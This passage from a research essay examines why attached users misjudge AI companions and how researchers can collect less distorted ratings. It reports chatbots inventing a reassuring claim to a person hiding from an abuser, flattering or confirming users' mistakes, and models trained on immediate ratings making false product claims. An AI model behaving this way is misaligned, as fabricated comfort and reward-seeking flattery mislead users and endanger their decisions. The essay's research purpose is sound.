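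Asking users directly won't reveal a harm that they experience as a benefit. Volpato and colleagues also collected 75 chat transcripts for their diary study of emotional support from AI. In one, a participant who had cut off an abusive relative was afraid the relative would find them. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation and that none of their abusers had found or harassed them.

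A language model has no such caseload, so the reassurance was almost certainly invented. It may still have been a relief to read, but anyone who took fewer precautions because of it would have been in more danger. In the interview, the same participant worried that AI might say things just to comfort people. But being aware of this risk doesn't help much when someone badly wants to believe a particular reply.

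Such assertive advice was common, appearing in transcripts from 11 participants. The chatbot called its answer "the truth", for example, or an objective evaluation. Some participants said they trusted AI because it was objective. Volpato and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' own language may have contributed to this impression, and that attachment can be mistaken for emotional trust.

### From reliance to overreliance

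In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in conversations without asking users to name them. The team, mainly from Georgia Tech and the University of Southern California, analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, another companion app. The donors came from a survey of 303 companion users, apparently the one Hwang and colleagues ran.

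Nguyen and colleagues count heavy emotional use as overreliance only when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgment. Three to five people read each transcript, looking for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and visible harm appeared in 12 (10.5%).

Two of the 14 behaviours, confiding in the AI and treating it as a real companion, made up 62% of all instances, and both can be harmless. The 63.2% therefore does not mean that nearly two-thirds of users relied too much on their companions. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours, so an average across users would hide the few for whom the companion mattered most.

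In 13 transcripts, users deferred to the AI's judgment, which is closer to misplaced trust. Some asked whether they were overthinking a relationship or whether their reaction was justified. One told the companion they would hold it responsible if a breakup went badly. But Nguyen and colleagues did not grade the companions' advice, so we don't know how often this trust was misplaced.

Outside readers can misjudge these conversations too. One user thanked her companion for the relief that talking had brought her. The researchers present this as an example of dependency, which they count as a harm, but she might reasonably call it a benefit. The coding scheme has no matching list of benefits, so it can't show whether she was better or worse off overall. It also counts emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, and the two tend to appear together partly because they mean nearly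 the same thing.

The readers also saw only what people typed, so they might miss a harm that a user never mentioned to the companion, such as no longer calling her friends. Most of the harms they found were negative emotions, and users plainly recognised some of these. For example, when one man revealed that his wife had been unfaithful, Replika asked his name, and he told it he felt it wasn't listening.

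Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team is looking for warning signs by examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and users. Court documents have the opposite bias to a survey of contented users, since people who were helped by a chatbot have no reason to sue, but they can show how particular relationships went wrong.

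### Ratings after a companion changes

In 2023, Luka temporarily removed erotic role-play from Replika, and some users no longer recognised their companions. 404 Media reported that moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted crisis hotlines for people in distress. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a study in which Harvard researchers compared Reddit posts from before and after the update. They found that the daily share expressing fear, sadness, disgust or anger rose and stayed higher for close to a month.

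Users had lost a feature that some of them paid for, so part of this reaction was a fair judgment of quality. But the researchers also surveyed users, and those who thought their companion's identity had changed mourned more and reported worse mental health. This suggests people were reacting to the loss of a particular companion as well as a feature. This is only a correlation, though, and distraught users may be more inclined to say their companion is no longer itself.

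Newcomers' ratings could help separate a decline in an app's quality from users' grief, because newcomers have no earlier companion to miss. Suppose long-term users rate an app 85 before an update and 45 after it, while newcomers rate the old version 70 and the new one 60. The newcomers' ratings suggest the app became about 10 points worse. The other 30 points of the long-term users' drop could reflect grief, anger at the company, or a removed feature that mattered more to them than to newcomers. If much of it is grief, their original 85 probably reflected their attachment to the companion as well as the app's quality.

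The decline in negative posts doesn't show that the app hadn't become worse. Luka soon restored role-play for some users, and the angriest may have left the forum. As in the protest over GPT-4o, the people who post most may also be those with the most to lose.

Users' grief over an update can still be accurate evidence about trustworthiness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* lists a Spanish study of a Replika forum in which users described losing "a lifeline" when companions were wiped. An app that someone depends on in a crisis is less reliable if the company that owns it can change it overnight, however good its replies are. Students who praised Replika in 2021 couldn't have taken the 2023 update into account. An account that appeared to be Replika's posted the student survey on Reddit, and one user replied that the app might have been helpful in 2021 but had since become "mentally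 and emotionally abusive".

### What users know best

Users are still the best witnesses to their own comfort, and feeling heard is worth something in itself, even if the chatbot understood nothing.

Of the 24 participants who kept diaries for Volpato and colleagues, 22 described feeling better during or after a conversation than before it. They wrote these entries within hours, so they were less likely to misremember than someone looking back over a year. The diaries are good evidence of how participants felt, but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the improvement. People tended to open the chatbot when they felt bad, and some of those moods would have lifted anyway. One participant said that it had helped just "to type it all out", a benefit that a paper diary might also have provided.

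Reports of comfort can also change with what the chatbot does. One participant felt "unseen" by its replies, changed the instructions she had given it, and felt "more seen" the next time. Others complained that the answers were too long to take in, which is plausible because the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the participants' 38. Developers have no better source than users for learning whether replies feel cold, intrusive or tiring.

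Users can also judge some facts. Eleven of the participants trusted AI more after checking what it said, for instance against its sources or what a doctor had told them. Such checks are a sound basis for trust on the points checked, but much weaker evidence that the AI will answer the next question correctly, especially if nobody the users know could answer it.

The accounts of the 30 Replika users should also be taken seriously. They are good reason to run a proper trial and for Luka to avoid changing the app abruptly. They are also reliable evidence that some people turn to an AI companion when their lives are in danger, which a developer needs to know whether or not the companion saves them.

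Some diary participants valued AI for their own problems but would not recommend it to people with severe depression or thoughts of self-harm. They may have had little experience of such crises, since the study excluded anyone taking mental health medication. The 30 students had experienced such crises, but they could not know what would have happened without Replika.

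## Collecting user judgments that attachment distorts less

Researchers can get better evidence than the Replika survey provides by changing what they ask users, when they ask it and how they analyse the answers. Each change reduces one kind of error but leaves others. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from studies of flattery or ordinary advice, so we have to infer how well they would work with attached users.

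### Questions about what the chatbot did

Someone who is fond of a chatbot can answer "Do you trust this AI?" from fondness alone. Asking "Did it disagree with anything you said?" makes this less likely, because the user has to recall what happened.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) develops eight statements about a chatbot's behaviour, such as "Questioned A's assumptions" and "Showed excessive flattery". In one study, 291 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. Readers gave the flattering chatbots an average sycophancy score of 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging ones 2.70, a gap of 2.32 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen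 reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In a second sample, the gap was 1.57 standard deviations.

The first group's trust ratings had almost no relation to their sycophancy scores (a correlation of −0.08). Readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed too eager to please and more when it seemed enthusiastic, so the two reactions largely cancelled out. A developer who asked only about trust would have learned very little about how sycophantic the chatbots were.

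But these readers were judging strangers' conversations, and flattery may be harder to notice when you are the one receiving it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students each tried to fix two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did worse with the chatbot that confirmed their ideas but did not rate it significantly less helpful or reliable.

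They did rate the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, a difference that didn't show up in their answers to the general questions. But when interviewers asked how the chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Some noticed a difference but attributed it to their own prompts. Questions about behaviour therefore work best for things a user can easily see, such as whether the chatbot suggested another option. It is much harder for users to judge whether the chatbot agreed with them too much, because they have to know when they were wrong.

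### Asking outside the chat

An independent survey should reduce any politeness towards a chatbot that asks for its own rating, but not sincere overrating.

A break of days or weeks from the AI might reduce distortion in judgments that depend on the warmth of a recent conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that such a break is practical. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one.

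Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate ChatGPT's reliability, but another team could ask for estimates before and during the break. If estimates fell while people were away, recent contact had probably been raising them. Estimates might instead rise, since people can idealise what they miss. The most attached users would be hard to recruit. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regards a chatbot as a spouse would probably refuse.

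Researchers can also ask someone other than the user to read the conversation. Onlookers may ridicule a person who flatters the boss, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that bystanders rarely see a chatbot's flattery, so the user misses that correction. Some users seek a second opinion themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, in which people described checking ChatGPT's answers against other chatbots, search engines and books. Some pretended to be a different person to see whether its answer changed.

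Outside readers can judge whether a claim is true better than they can judge whether a reply was comforting. The raters in CompanionSim disliked affectionate replies that a long-term user might have welcomed. It therefore makes sense to have outsiders check the facts and to ask users how the conversation felt.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

When users rate advice right after receiving it, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, because the customer discovers the truth only after buying it.

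*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, introduces a way to train on later judgments without making people live through bad purchases. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the result. An evaluator sees the result before choosing the better of two conversations, and those choices train the chatbot. A false claim about the television no longer helps the chatbot, because it can't change what the evaluator later learns about the product.

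The team trained one model on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback. A language model gave both kinds of feedback in place of human evaluators. The team then tested the models with 200 real people, who each needed a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

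| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

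The first ratings barely showed which model was better. For the model trained on immediate feedback, they also did not correlate significantly with true utility. Because the same people rated the service before and after learning the outcome, a change of raters can't explain the fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65.

This is strong evidence for collecting later ratings when one fact shows whether the chatbot was right, but personal advice seldom produces such a clear result. If a friendship ends after a user follows a chatbot's advice, she may decide that the friend was never worth keeping. An attached user may also blame herself for following the advice badly. In later surveys, researchers should therefore first ask users what happened and then ask them to judge the chatbot.

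Researchers can wait for real outcomes, at least in a paid study. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing had not improved more than the control group's.

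To learn how its AI's advice turned out, a company would have to contact users itself, including those who seemed delighted at the time. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone may regret acting on Claude's advice and never return to the conversation to say so.

### What people do with the advice

Observing how much people rely on an AI avoids having to interpret what they mean by "trust", much as the goodbye test in the UK trials checked what people said about their attachment. But people's reports of their own reliance may not match their behavior. Zhao and colleagues had some participants give up AI for 14 days and others for one day. Two weeks after their breaks ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. These data were too imprecise to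 prove the reports wrong, but a researcher with only the reports would have been too confident in them.

Even a user's report of following a chatbot's advice can be hard to interpret, because trying a suggestion about watercolours requires much less trust than leaving a job. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 59.5% of the people who had discussed only their hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

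Researchers also have to check whether the advice was good. Bo and colleagues coded each step of the students' work and found that the students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but spent significantly more of their time relying on unhelpful advice with the chatbot that confirmed their mistakes. Counting only how often the students took advice would not have revealed this difference.

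One student rejected the corrective chatbot's accurate warning about a fault in the program and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had given the warning. We expect attached users to make the opposite error, and the researchers could recognise this one only because they had planted the fault themselves.

Logs work well for programming because they can capture both the advice and the result. For advice about people's lives, a company has to combine logs with a later survey, because it can see that a user asked for a message to her sister but not whether she sent it.

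### Following up people who left

To get answers from people who lost trust and quit, researchers need permission to contact them outside the app.

Statistical methods can only partly make up for the missing answers of people who drop out. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, though dropout did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The researchers used the recorded answers to adjust for the missing ones, which works if the recorded answers are a good guide to the rest. It fails for a user who gives ten positive ratings, then receives terrible advice and never opens the app again.

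Zhao and colleagues gave their control group a one-day break from AI partly to prevent uneven dropout, since both groups would then have agreed to give up AI for a time. But 76% of the 14-day group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Differences in who answered could therefore partly explain why the 14-day group still reported less loneliness in that survey.

A few answers from people who left can narrow the uncertainty a good deal. Suppose 100 people try an app, 20 quit, and 72 of the 80 who stay call it safe. If nobody contacts the 20 who quit, the share of all 100 who would call it safe could be from 72% to 92%. If researchers reach ten of them and three call it safe, the range shrinks to between 75% and 85%. The ten who answered needn't be typical, because the range allows for any answers from the other ten.

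### Reporting by attachment and capping heavy raters

An overall average can hide the ratings of a small group of attached users. If 95 unattached users rate a chatbot 70 and five attached users rate it 95, the average is 71. Reporting results by level of attachment shows both groups. Sharma and colleagues' thumbs-up ratings lack this breakdown.

Measuring attachment can be quick. In the UK trials, Kirk and colleagues' main measure was a single question about sadness, asked once a week. Attachment is best measured before people see the answers they will rate, because one bad answer could lower both their attachment and their rating. Researchers also need to measure how well the chatbot performed for attached and less attached users, since it may serve attached users better.

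When ratings are used for training, a developer can limit how much each user's ratings count. In the earlier example, 5% of users were attached but supplied 39% of the ratings, and the warm, less accurate answer would win about 52% of comparisons. If the developer gave every user the same total weight, attached users would account for 5% of the ratings and the warm answer would win about 40% of comparisons, so the preference model would score the accurate answer higher.

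A cap doesn't require anyone to decide who is attached, and it also limits others who rate unusually often, such as enthusiastic testers. But it leaves each rating as biased as before, and it may not protect attached users. Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat susceptible users differently even when they were only 2% of users. To protect attached users, the developer also needs a better reward.

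### Correction with planted answers

Researchers can try to correct a user's estimates of a chatbot's reliability if they first measure that user's errors. They mix in answers whose accuracy they already know, ask the user how reliable the chatbot is on each topic, and compare the estimates with its actual accuracy. Some users test ChatGPT in a similar way. Noshin and colleagues quote a person with a startup who deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all.

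User B, the attached user in the first example, estimated 92% where the truth was 90% and 84% where it was 50%, which gave the line

estimate = 74 + 0.2 × true reliability

Suppose B now says the chatbot is 86% reliable on a third topic, where nobody knows the truth. Turning the formula around gives

true reliability = (86 − 74) ÷ 0.2 = 60%

The correction has removed 26 points of apparent overrating, but it also magnifies small errors. If B was a little cheerful that day and would normally have said 83, the result should have been 45%, so a 3-point error in the estimate has become a 15-point error in the result.

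| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 16 + 0.8 × truth | 74 + 0.2 × truth |
| True reliability implied by an estimate of 86 | 87.5% | 60% |
| Error caused by a 3-point slip | 3.75 points | 15 points |

User A's slip grows much less because A's estimates follow the truth more closely. Averaging many estimates from B would help, but random error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so B would have to give 16 independent estimates to match the precision of one from A. If B is cheerful about the chatbot every day, B's slips aren't independent and averaging won't remove them.

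The line is also uncertain. If B had said 89 instead of 92 about cooking, the fitted sensitivity would be 0.125, and an estimate of 86 on the new topic would imply an accuracy of about 66% instead of 60%. Researchers would need many planted answers, at several levels of accuracy, before relying on the correction.

Correction works best for a constant error. Someone who always estimates 10 points too high has a sensitivity of 1, so researchers can subtract 10 without losing any information. At the other extreme, a user who says 90 whatever the chatbot does has a sensitivity of zero. The formula then divides by zero, and researchers cannot correct the estimate because 90 is equally consistent with a chatbot that is always right and one that is always wrong.

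It would also be wrong to plant bad advice in the conversations that matter most, such as those with someone in crisis, so researchers would have to use harmless questions. But B may judge cooking answers quite differently from advice about a dying parent, and a line fitted to the cooking judgments could be badly wrong for correcting judgments of that advice.

### Objections to discounting attached users

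A developer that gives attached users' ratings less weight may overlook the people who often have the most to lose when a chatbot changes. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming replies, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided. Treating every such preference as a distortion could make the chatbot worse for people with little other support.

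This objection is strong when users are judging what the chatbot should be like, but much weaker when they are judging whether its answers are true. A lonely user's wish for a gentler tone should count fully, but her belief that the chatbot gets drug doses right needs checking like anyone else's. Developers can therefore correct for attachment only in users' estimates of accuracy. They should also investigate every report of harm, however attached the person making it is.

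It is also hard to decide whose answers to discount, because researchers disagree about what attachment is and their scales measure different things. Automated labels are sometimes wrong. Sharma and colleagues' classifier was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged some who made Claude call them "Master". Keeping a record of users' attachment creates a privacy risk too, because the company can see which customers would find it hardest to leave.

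Planted answers partly avoid this problem because they measure a person's errors directly. Users' influence would depend on how well they spot the chatbot's mistakes, whether or not they are attached to it. However, people with more education may spot more of the mistakes, so this approach could unfairly discount the judgments of people with less.

Developers could rely on experts or AI models instead, but these make mistakes as well. Luettgau and colleagues used ratings from clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to train a model to grade how harmful advice is. The model chose the correct level on a five-level scale 70% of the time. A version that only separated safe from harmful advice was right 96% of the time, but its test compared the two lowest levels with the two highest, which left out the borderline cases.

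Even 96% may not be enough when harm is rare. After reviewing the flagged replies by hand, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all replies, or about 9 in 10,000, were potentially harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless replies would raise about 400 false alarms for every 9 potentially harmful replies, so people would still have to check what it flagged.

Rehani and colleagues had three AI models apply their sycophancy scale to 838 conversations. The models' scores separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, even more than human readers' scores had. But the researchers had told those chatbots to behave in opposite ways, so the test doesn't show whether the models would detect milder flattery. Each model also rated each conversation only once, so it's unclear whether it would give the same score again.

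Experts and models can't tell from a transcript what the user did next. They may approve a careful reply that the user misunderstood, or condemn a blunt one that persuaded her to see a doctor. Researchers therefore still have to ask users how they understood a reply and what they did afterward.
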